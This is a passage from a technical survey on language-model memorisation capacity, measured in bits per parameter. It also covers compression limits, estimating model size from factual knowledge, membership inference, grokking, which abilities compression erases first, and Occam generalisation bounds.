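| 1 | 3.93 / 4.23 | 3.74 / 3.92 | 3.61 / 3.65 | 2.88 / 3.12 |
| 2 | 3.56 / 4.16 | 3.94 / 4.08 | 3.89 / 3.99 | 3.66 / 4.01 |
| 4 | 3.37 / 3.92 | 3.39 / 3.98 | 3.53 / 3.78 | 3.51 / 3.68 |
| 8 | 2.86 / 3.02 | 3.19 / 3.83 | 3.49 / 3.89 | 3.65 / 3.96 |

In one-layer models, the bits per parameter fall as width grows, but in eight-layer models they rise, a difference the averages don't show. A single figure such as 3.6 is therefore only a rough guide, even within this family of models.

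Switching from BF16 to FP32 adds 16 bits to every weight but increases the training data each weight holds by only about 0.3 bits. This fits the earlier finding that the low-order bits of trained weights are mostly noise.

These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture can hold, because gradient descent does not always find the weights that would store the most. The figures also depend on training time. Morris and colleagues' model stored roughly 20% and 45% less on their two largest datasets, of four and eight million strings, than on smaller ones, and they expected it to store more with further training. In a run of a million steps, each of eight million strings appears only about 256 times.

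Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters that they had first trained on Wikipedia text. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time still added a few per cent. Strings the model had not seen provide a check on the method, and the model saved less than a quarter of a bit on each of them on average.

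### Why the figure varies

Tan and colleagues were mainly interested in LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a model whose original weights stay fixed. On the same 2.2-million-parameter model, these adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. Of two adapters with about 37,000 weights each, the one on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03. The difference was larger earlier in training, when the feed-forward adapter stored nearly twice as much as the attention adapter, so part of the difference reflects how fast each adapter learns.

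In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a detail of the set-up distorted the measurement. An adapter on a model with random, untrained weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight, compared with 2.80 on the model trained on Wikipedia. The untrained model's output layer was scaled so low that no adapter could give a token a probability above about 2%. At 2%, a token still takes 5.6 bits to encode, so an adapter could save only about half of the 11 bits, however much it had stored. When they added a single trainable number that multiplies the output scores, the adapter on the untrained model stored 3.23 bits per weight and the one on the Wikipedia model stored 2.96. The original gap is therefore not evidence that an adapter needs the knowledge in a trained model to store information efficiently.

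The number of bits a parameter can hold also depends on the type of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which transformers memorised random labels instead of random strings. Storage again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter.

### Storing facts

A model that can recite random strings might still be unable to answer questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much usable knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, and trained models on short biographies. Each person's attributes carry 47.6 bits. The names also carry information, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. With a million people, this adds log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits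 per person, for a total of about 55 million bits.

An ordinary average of the loss over all words would be misleading here, since most words in a biography are not facts. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the loss only over the words that give names and attributes. If the model needs a bits to encode a name and b bits to encode that person's attributes, the stored knowledge is

N × [(log₂ N₀ − a) + (47.6 − b)],

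where N is the number of people and N₀ the number of possible names. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a peak ratio of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. At this rate, a million biographies need about 30 million parameters. With 100 presentations per fact, the peak ratio fell to about 1 bit. One pass through the data can present a fact many times, because the same fact can appear in many different sentences.

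Most of this knowledge was usable. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The number of correct answers largely matched what the models could recite, although it was lower by a factor of 1.2 for models at the limit of their capacity.

Several differences may explain why facts give 2 bits per parameter and random strings about 3.5. Morris and colleagues trained longer relative to the amount of data. With 100,000 strings, a million steps show each string about 20,000 times. They also counted every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li left out whatever the model has to learn about wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found a slightly lower capacity ratio when each person had only one fixed biography, which they attribute to the model also memorising sentence structure.

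The amount of information that a single cue retrieves may also affect the number of bits measured per parameter. The figures are highest for long strings, where a few tokens are enough to identify everything that follows, and lowest for separate labels. Such an effect would explain this ranking, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers memorise random binary sequences after fewer presentations, and that the largest can do so after one. Training on random sequences also made later ones easier to memorise. A low measurement of bits per parameter after a short training run may therefore reflect slow learning more than limited capacity.

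### Width, precision and the theoretical limits

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments underestimated how much transformers can store because the training was too short and the settings were poorly tuned. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times and used an automatic search to tune the settings.

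The required width d grew only logarithmically with the number of facts N. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

so for large N, doubling the number of facts adds about two to the width. The experiments covered 45 to 49,920 facts, and across that range a statistical test rejected the alternative formulas, including a power law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the width grew much faster, roughly as N^0.75.

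This seems to contradict the other experiments, where storage was proportional to the number of parameters. For the largest dataset, a width of 19 was enough, which gives 4,617 parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

This is because most of the parameters are in an embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors and has a row of d numbers for every entity and relation. With 16,640 entities and three relations, this table has about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for every dataset with 1,560 or more facts. The logarithmic law describes the width, while the total number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of facts.

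Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the embedding table much shorter. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, this works out to 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96.

These results are close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite the much longer training, so training time alone probably doesn't explain why random strings give higher values. Part of the difference comes from requiring perfect recall. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter memorised 98% of the information in 800 random strings, or 1.0 bit per trained weight. With 3,200 strings it memorised only 54%, but that was 2.2 bits per weight. A network stores the most information when it is trained on more than it can memorise, and it then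 makes many errors.

In theory, a transformer can memorise data with far fewer parameters than any of these experiments needed. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a transformer to memorise a label for each of N input sequences, and that no transformer with fewer can memorise every possible assignment of labels. The upper bound assumes that any two different token vectors are at least a certain distance apart. Without such an assumption, memorising N arbitrary data points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

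Kajitsuka and Sato's construction stores N labels in about √N parameters, but each parameter is a number with about √N binary digits. A million yes-or-no labels would need roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or about a million bits in total, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No construction can use far fewer bits, because the weights have to distinguish all 2^N ways to assign N such labels. At 16 bits per parameter, the number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to N. The FP32 results show that training, unlike this construction, makes little use of additional digits.

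### From stored data to a limit on compression

The same counting argument gives a lower limit on a network's compressed size. Suppose a network has memorised C bits of random data, and someone compresses the network to K bits. K bits have 2^K possible values, so the decompressor can produce at most 2^K different networks. Each of these reproduces only one dataset, and there are 2^C equally likely datasets. Compression to K bits can therefore preserve the data for at most a fraction 2^(K−C) of the datasets. If K is 100 bits smaller than C, this fraction is below one in 10^30.

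The argument also covers networks that have memorised their data only in part. Suppose the dataset contains T bits and the compressed network encodes it in R bits. The network and the encoded data together are then a two-part code of K + R bits. For all but a share 2^−k of datasets, this code cannot be more than k bits shorter than T, so

K ≥ (T − R) − k.

Here T − R is the number of bits the compressed network has memorised, so the network's description can be shorter than T − R bits only by luck.

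For a model with 8 billion parameters, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The model takes 16 gigabytes in BF16. If random data filled it to capacity, no method could compress the model more than about 4.4 times without losing some of the data. Four bits per weight would be just enough to hold the data. At 3 bits per weight, the compressed model would have only 24 billion bits and would lose at least 4.8 billion bits of the data. These numbers assume that a result for models with up to 20 million parameters also holds for one 400 times larger.

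In practice, compression can lose data well before it reaches this limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to round their models' weights to 8 bits, the stored knowledge hardly changed, but at 4 bits it fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Four bits per weight had enough room for all of the knowledge, so the loss must come from the rounding method or from the way training had spread the facts over the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest including the rounding in the training.

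The limit applies only if the receiver cannot get the data another way. A designer who knew the dataset in advance could build it into the architecture and need no parameters at all, so Allen-Zhu and Li state their lower bound for randomly chosen datasets.

### Why an ordinary language model can be smaller

Capacity is a maximum, and an ordinary language model may store much less. The counting argument depends on how much independent data the model has memorised, not on the model's size. General rules also take up room in the weights, but they can have short descriptions, such as the 58-character program for addition modulo 113.

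Compression results for real models illustrate the difference. The model above is filled with 28.8 billion bits of perfectly memorised strings, which contain 2.6 billion tokens. Allowing its loss to rise by 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per token lowers the limit by only 1.9 billion bits, to about 3.4 bits per parameter. Lifar and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-1B to about 2 bits per weight at the same tolerance. This is consistent with the limit because they measured the loss on Wikipedia text, and predicting that text does not require everything the model has memorised. The requential code gives firmer evidence because it reproduces the student model exactly, at a rate near 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal training.

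*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for random facts in a language model is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because regularisation discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up much of the remaining capacity. The argument is theoretical, but Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that the composition of the training data can have a large effect on capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies that appeared too rarely for the model to learn, its capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each of those facts still appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Replacing the rare biographies with highly repetitive text did not reduce capacity.

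These results don't show that every language model is far below its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but the text on the web contains far more. A small model trained on trillions of tokens might come much closer to its capacity than a compute-optimal one. Deriving a lower limit on how much a particular model stores would require recovering data from it and counting only the bits that general rules could not supply.

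### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If each parameter holds only a few bits, a model that knows many facts must have many parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to estimate the unpublished sizes of commercial models. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out from other knowledge. Someone who knows only that a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits to specify the year.

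Li estimates the size of a closed model from its accuracy on 1,311 questions, which remained after ambiguous ones were removed. The estimates rely on a line fitted to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Among these models, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance (R² = 0.910). The calibration is necessary because we can infer almost nothing about size from the storage the answers need. Even at 20 bits each, they would fit into fewer than 10,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter.

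The estimates are rough, and a difference of five percentage points in accuracy is enough to double one. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in both directions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters, so the uncertainty for models that large is probably even greater.

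Two of Li's findings support the idea that size limits factual knowledge. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their synthetic experiments, where such models used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, newer models knew barely more facts than older ones, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month.

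However, the method assumes that the closed models saw these facts about as often in training as the open ones did. In Allen-Zhu and Li's results, a tenfold difference in how often facts were presented changed the stored knowledge by a factor of two at the same model size. The method also counts a refusal to answer as a missing fact. Its estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 fall from 1.3 trillion parameters to 538 billion and then 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

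## Telling memorised data from general rules

With ordinary text, unlike random strings, a model may complete a sentence correctly because its training data included that sentence or because it has learned the language and the subject. Morris and colleagues again measure memorisation by how many fewer bits it takes to encode a passage with the trained model than with a reference model, which here represents general knowledge.

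### Memorisation and double descent on real text

For these experiments they cut FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, into sequences of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates again after cutting, because 1–2% of the sequences would otherwise have been repeats. They then trained models of several sizes on different amounts of this text and compared them with two reference models. One had the same number of parameters as the model under test but had trained on the whole dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation text and could be much larger.

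The number of memorised bits, measured against the oracle, rises with the size of the training set until it is close to the model's capacity, and then falls. An example shows why it might fall. A model with 9 million parameters can store about 32 million bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. If the reference needs 5 bits per token, each 64-token sequence contains 320 bits that can't be predicted from general knowledge, and 100,000 sequences fill the model. With a million sequences, the model has room for only 32 bits of each. A general pattern that saves one bit per token would save 64 bits on every sequence, and the model has to store it only once.

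The loss on unseen text peaks at about the same point, rising as the training set approaches the model's capacity and dropping quickly once the data exceed it. This is a case of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. Earlier studies had related double descent to the ratio of data to parameters, whereas Morris and colleagues expressed both the dataset and the capacity in bits. In their text experiments, the peak came at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model.

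They suggest that a model which can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces general rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same double descent with random strings, which have no rules to find. With random strings, the test loss can fall only because the model stops making confident wrong guesses about strings it has never seen.

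### What counts as general depends on the reference

Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the trained model, 120 with a reference of the same size and 90 with the oracle. The model has memorised 20 bits of the passage when measured against the reference, but none when measured against the oracle. A weak reference makes ordinary knowledge look like memorisation, and a strong one can hide details that the model stored.

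Both references had also trained on datasets that included the smaller model's training text. The measurement counts anything the reference can predict as general knowledge, including passages the reference has itself memorised. A museum's founding year doesn't follow from any rule, but if it occurs in many documents, a large reference may have learned to predict it, and then the year doesn't count as memorised.

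The formula also has a small upward bias. For each passage, it uses whichever model predicts better but doesn't count the bit needed to tell the receiver which model it used. Two models that are equally good on average still differ by a few bits on most passages, so the formula would give a positive amount of memorisation even for text the trained model has never seen. Applying it to such text would show how large the bias is.

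Using a reference model trained on the same data except for the passage in question avoids some of these problems. Morris and colleagues point out that counterfactual memorisation, an earlier measure of how much a single example affects training, is a special case of their definition with such a reference. This approach needs extra training runs, which take a lot of compute for large models.

### Detecting whether a text was in the training set

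Membership inference means deciding whether a model was trained on a particular text. Morris and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to flag any text whose loss is below a threshold as training data. They scored the results by F1, on which random guessing gets 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were in the training set with the share of training texts that were flagged.

The method works well when the dataset is small relative to the model's capacity and gets worse as the dataset grows. With their fitted constants, the scaling law is

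F1 = ½ · [1 + 1.34 · σ(1.13 − 0.034r)], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and r is proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the capacity. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, which would make membership easiest to detect in the largest datasets. Only the ratio given here reproduces the dataset sizes in their tests.) For small r the score is close to 1, and for large r it approaches 0.5.

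The researchers fitted the law to small models, then tested it on two larger ones using dataset sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
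| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, but the middle ones, where the curve is steepest, miss by 4 and 9 points. The law still predicts the overall decline correctly for a model far larger than those it was fitted to. At 64 tokens per sequence, a score of 0.55 corresponds to only about 7 tokens per parameter. Current language models train on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, so the law predicts that this method will do no better than chance on them.

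This prediction is about the average text. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more data than it had the capacity to store, the sequences with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, though the dataset was mostly English. The model could recite one Japanese sequence in full when given a single token. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the data, so repetition can't explain this. Their paper gives the size of the training set as 260,000 sequences in one place and 65,536 in another, and only the larger number seems big enough to exceed the model's capacity.

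### Extraction and short prompts

Most earlier research defined memorisation by what a model can be made to output. Carlini and colleagues (2019) counted a string as memorised if the model produces the second half when given the first. Nasr and colleagues (2023) accepted any prompt that gets the model to produce the text. But with enough effort, people can get a language model to output almost anything, and a long prompt may itself contain the text.

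Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by limiting the length of the prompt. As Morris and colleagues describe it, their definition counts a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. This is a measure of compression, with the prompt as the compressed text and the model as the decompressor. Morris and colleagues object that it can't distinguish memorised text from text that is easy to generate, since a short prompt can also make a model write "cat" a thousand times or work out 2^100. They also consider prompts a poor way to compress text, because the shortest prompt anyone finds is often longer than the text itself. A model may therefore have stored a text even if no one finds a short prompt that produces it.

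Extraction and code length can give conflicting results in both directions. If training reduces the code length of a 50-token passage from 200 bits to 40, the model has memorised 160 bits. But if one token in the middle still has a probability of only 1%, the model will get that token wrong when it always picks the most probable continuation. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could not extract a single sequence, although membership inference reached an F1 score of 0.97.

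A model can also complete a passage it has never seen. In one experiment, models given the first 32 tokens of a sequence completed every training sequence correctly when the training set was very small. As the training set grew, the rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for sequences outside the training set, which was above zero. With the largest datasets, then, the successful extractions came from generalisation. Extraction shows whether someone can get a text out of a model, which is what matters for privacy and copyright. Finding out whether the model stored the text also requires a comparison with what a model could predict without having trained on it.

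### Grokking as a fall in complexity

In grokking, a network changes from memorising to generalising while the dataset stays the same. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the rest, and only after many more training steps did their accuracy on unseen examples rise abruptly to 100%. (Morris and colleagues use the same word for the point at which a growing dataset fills a model, which is a different comparison.)

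The training loss is near zero before and after the change, so DeMoss and colleagues instead tracked the compressed size of their networks throughout training. They replaced each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, keeping the fewest singular values that added up to a chosen share of the total, unless the factors took up more room than the matrix. Then they rounded all the numbers to multiples of a common step. If the loss had changed by less than ε, they compressed the result with bzip2 and recorded the file size. They searched automatically for the share and step that gave the smallest file.

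The compressed size rose while the networks memorised, peaked at about the time they had fitted the training data, and fell as they generalised. This happened for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, as long as training included regularisation (a penalty or disturbance that discourages complex solutions). Without regularisation, the networks never generalised and their compressed size usually stayed high.

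Weight decay, the usual form of regularisation, is enough to cause grokking, but it only limits the size of the weights and can leave a lot of information in their last digits. DeMoss and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training, which makes those digits useless, and penalised matrices whose singular values are spread out. The resulting networks were the most compressible, partly because the penalty favours the low-rank matrices that the compressor exploits.

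The absolute sizes are a poor guide to how briefly the networks can be described. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than bzip2 produces from the raw weights. At that ratio, a one-layer network with 6.3 million bits in its matrices would still take up very roughly 150,000 to 200,000 bits, more than the 87,000 in the whole addition table and hundreds of times the length of the program that prints it. The rise and fall in size is informative only because the researchers applied the same method at every step of training.

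Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure what the network computes and ignore how its weights are stored. Their linear mapping number estimates how many separate linear functions are needed to imitate the network on a given set of inputs. For each pair of inputs, they move from one to the other in a straight line and check how closely the outputs also follow a straight line. This gives a table of similarities between 0 and 1. They divide the absolute values of the table's eigenvalues by their sum and compute the entropy S of the results in bits. The linear mapping number is 2^S. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with perfect similarity within each group and none between groups, the linear mapping number is 3.

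They applied it to addition modulo 31, combinations of permutations, and bitwise XOR on five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the number decreased between memorisation and generalisation, and its relationship with test loss was more linear than that of the weight norm. This supports the idea of hidden simplification, using a measure that noise in unused weights does not affect.

For XOR, however, the number rose again briefly after the network had generalised, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can handle each of the five digits with four cases, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), or with three if it treats the two mixed pairs alike, which would give totals of 20 and 15. If so, networks can switch between two correct solutions of different complexity, but they did not look inside the networks to confirm this.

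The linear mapping number gave a useful signal only in the first hidden layer, and it is also low for an untrained network because such a network is almost linear. Liu and colleagues interpret the number as information by multiplying it by the size of one linear mapping, but an actual code would also have to record which mapping applies to each input.

Cullen and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in one-hidden-layer networks learning addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples increased, even though they estimated it from the training data alone. The sum of the loss's second derivatives, a common measure of curvature, followed the same course until the network had generalised. After that, curvature rose while the LLC kept falling, so the solution would have seemed to be growing more complex if judged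 by curvature alone.

Cullen and colleagues also found that networks of every width they tried generalised, but the final LLC grew in proportion to the width. They conclude that a wide network's solution isn't just the small network's solution plus unused units. Two networks can therefore compute the same sums and have very different LLCs, which complicates the idea that grokking ends in one simple solution.

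Their formulas also do not predict that the LLC falls. With 1,024 hidden units, the formula for early training, when only the output weights have moved much, gives an LLC of at most 27,136. The formula for the trained network gives 80,896. The two values are not strictly comparable because the first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, and the second gives too high a value if some units duplicate each other. The evidence that the LLC falls is experimental. The theory covers which solution is preferable as data accumulate, but does not predict when training will move from one to the other.

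### What compression removes first

If memorised details and general rules occupy different parts of the weights, compression might remove one before the other. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that compressing image classifiers reduces accuracy most on rare and unusual images, even when average accuracy barely changes. Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that pruning language models impairs their recall of facts before it impairs their use of information in the prompt.

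Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the directions in the weights that memorised text depends on. A small change to the weights in such a direction can sharply raise the loss on one passage but leave all others unaffected. If the loss along a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest, the average curvature is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Directions in which the loss curves sharply for single passages are therefore nearly flat on average, so a compressor that preserves the average loss will tend to discard them first.

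They estimated the average curvature of a matrix by recording its inputs and the gradients at its outputs over about 20 million tokens. They decomposed the matrix into components, each combining one principal direction of the inputs with one of the gradients. They ranked the components by the product of the variances along those two directions and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data, they edited three layers and kept enough components to retain 60% of the total curvature.

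The edit cut the model's rate of exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on a set of memorised training passages, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of historical quotations. It raised perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, or 0.26 bits per token. The fraction of its original score that the model retained varied widely across other abilities.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
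| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model could still name the largest cities of nearly as many countries as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies, a much rarer kind of fact, fell by 78%. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

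An experiment with image classifiers gives clearer evidence that a network can retain a general rule even where memorised data overrides it. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. Editing the network reduced how often it gave these images their random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised how often it gave them the correct labels from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

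For the language model, the size of the contrast depends partly on the method. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing how well the edit suppressed memorised passages, so recitation was bound to fall most. Recitation is also a strict test, because one wrong token can change the rest of the passage. The edited model may still encode many of these passages in far fewer bits than a model that wasn't trained on them, and only a comparison of code lengths would show how much it has lost. Removing the smallest singular values from another layer reduced recitation about as much as the curvature method did, so the separation doesn't require the curvature calculation.

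Scores on the other tasks are also hard to compare. On true-or-false questions, a model that drops from 80% to 76% keeps 95% of its raw score but only 87% of its advantage over guessing. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, argue that such differences explain much of the disagreement about what compression removes. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including GPTQ and two pruning methods, and tested 16 short-answer tasks in four answer formats. After correcting for chance, they fitted the share of ability that remains as

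share kept ≈ e^(−nh),

where h is the strength of the damage and n the fragility of the task. When a task with n = 1 has lost half its score, one with n = 2 has lost three quarters.

Tasks ranked similarly by fragility whether the model was compressed or randomly damaged by adding noise or deleting units (the median correlation between compression and random damage within the same model was 0.875). Capitals of well-known countries were among the last things to fail, while general-knowledge exam questions were more fragile than the average task, so facts as a group did not fail first. The margin by which the intact model scored the right answer above the best wrong one predicted survival. Arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to the sum.

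Within a task, compression erased facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer occurs in a large public training corpus. Among facts the model knew before compression, this frequency had a correlation of about 0.4 with survival, but hardly any when the answer was a code supplied in the prompt. For capitals, survival was related to the frequency of the city but not of the country. This may be why an earlier study, which sorted facts by the entity in the question, found that compression spared obscure ones.

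The answer format had an even larger effect. Under compression, fragility was 1.4 times as high when the model had to write the answer as when it had to choose one, and 6.5 times as high when it had to write the answer twice. Many published comparisons test recall with written answers and reasoning with multiple choice. Wang and Bagci could recalculate 13 published rankings. In nine of them, the gap shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared answers in the same format.

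Under GPTQ, their ranking differed from one model to another, and it did not hold reliably for long answers such as code or step-by-step reasoning. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also reports that removing whole layers reduced accuracy on basic arithmetic, a general skill, to an average of 29% across models, and that further training did not fully restore it. So general rules don't always outlast memorised facts. Addition can be written as a very short program, but a network may carry it out with weights that tolerate little error.

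Memorised passages survive ordinary quantisation better than they survive the edit by Merullo and colleagues. *Bits and Memories* (2026) finds that quantisation erases memorised passages faster than it reduces general ability. Even so, a billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits kept about 95% of its ability and still reproduced over 70% of the passages it had memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost about two thirds of their stored facts at 4 bits, but they were full to capacity. An ordinary model may store the few passages it memorises more redundantly.

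### Short descriptions can still contain whole passages

A model with a low total description length can still store particular passages verbatim, because the total limits only their combined size. For example, a model with a billion weights and an exact description of 1 bit per weight can hold at most a billion bits. If it trained on 20 billion tokens and general knowledge leaves 3 bits per token unexplained, the training text contains 60 billion unexplained bits, and the model can hold less than 2% of them. But a 50-token passage needs only 150 bits, so the model could store more than six million such passages. The total does not show how the model divides its bits between passages and rules, and the rarest passages may get a disproportionate share, as with the Japanese sequence that a full model recited from one token.

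We can infer even less about the original model from a lossy description. A fifty-token passage among billions of tokens has almost no effect on the average loss, so a compressor can erase it without exceeding its tolerance. The short description then limits only what the compressed copy can contain, and the original model may still reproduce the passage.

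## What a short description proves about performance on new data

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples and still do badly on new data. A model with a short description has little room for memorised examples, which limits the generalisation gap, the amount by which its loss on new data exceeds its training loss.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the loss on any example lies in a range of width B, and the N training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that the sender and receiver agreed on a code for models before seeing the examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

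test loss ≤ training loss + B · √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)),

where K is the length of the model's codeword in bits and the test loss is the expected loss on a new draw from the same distribution.

For a single model chosen in advance, the training loss is an average of N independent values. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of this average being below the test loss by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²/B²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all candidates at once. The proof divides the failure probability δ among them, giving a model with a K-bit codeword the share δ · 2^−K. These shares add up to at most δ because, by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−K over all codewords of a valid code is at most 1. Setting Hoeffding's bound equal to the share and solving for t gives the formula.

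A model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has a K of 16 billion. With 20 billion samples, the fraction under the root is 0.277, so the gap is at most 0.53B. At 4 bits per parameter the limit is 0.26B, and at 1 bit it is 0.13B. The term ln(1/δ) hardly matters, since it is only 4.6 for 99% confidence. Halving the limit requires a quarter of the bits or four times the data.

Models that make no training errors have a stronger guarantee. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that their error rate on new data is at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N. For the table of sums modulo 113, with 2,554 training entries, the 464-bit program has an error rate of at most 12.8% at 99% confidence. A model that stores the answers in 17,400 bits fits the training data equally well, but the limit on its error rate is 473%. A limit that is no better than random guessing is called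 vacuous.

The Occam bound is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The general version applies to a distribution Q over models and replaces K ln 2 with KL(Q‖P), where P is a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. KL(Q‖P) is also the net description length of noisy weights in bits-back coding.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) explains that the length of any valid code can serve as K. An inefficient code only loosens the guarantee. The receiver can already have anything that does not depend on the samples, including a large pretrained model, and K then only has to count the changes from fine-tuning.

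### From documents to tokens

The 20 billion samples in the example cannot be tokens of ordinary text, because each token depends on the ones before it. An article that has mentioned whales ten times will probably mention them again. Whole documents are closer to independent draws, but if each has 1,000 tokens, 20 billion tokens make only 20 million samples, and the limit at 1 bit per parameter rises from 0.13B to 4.2B. Bringing the limit back to 0.13B would require a description of 0.001 bits per parameter.

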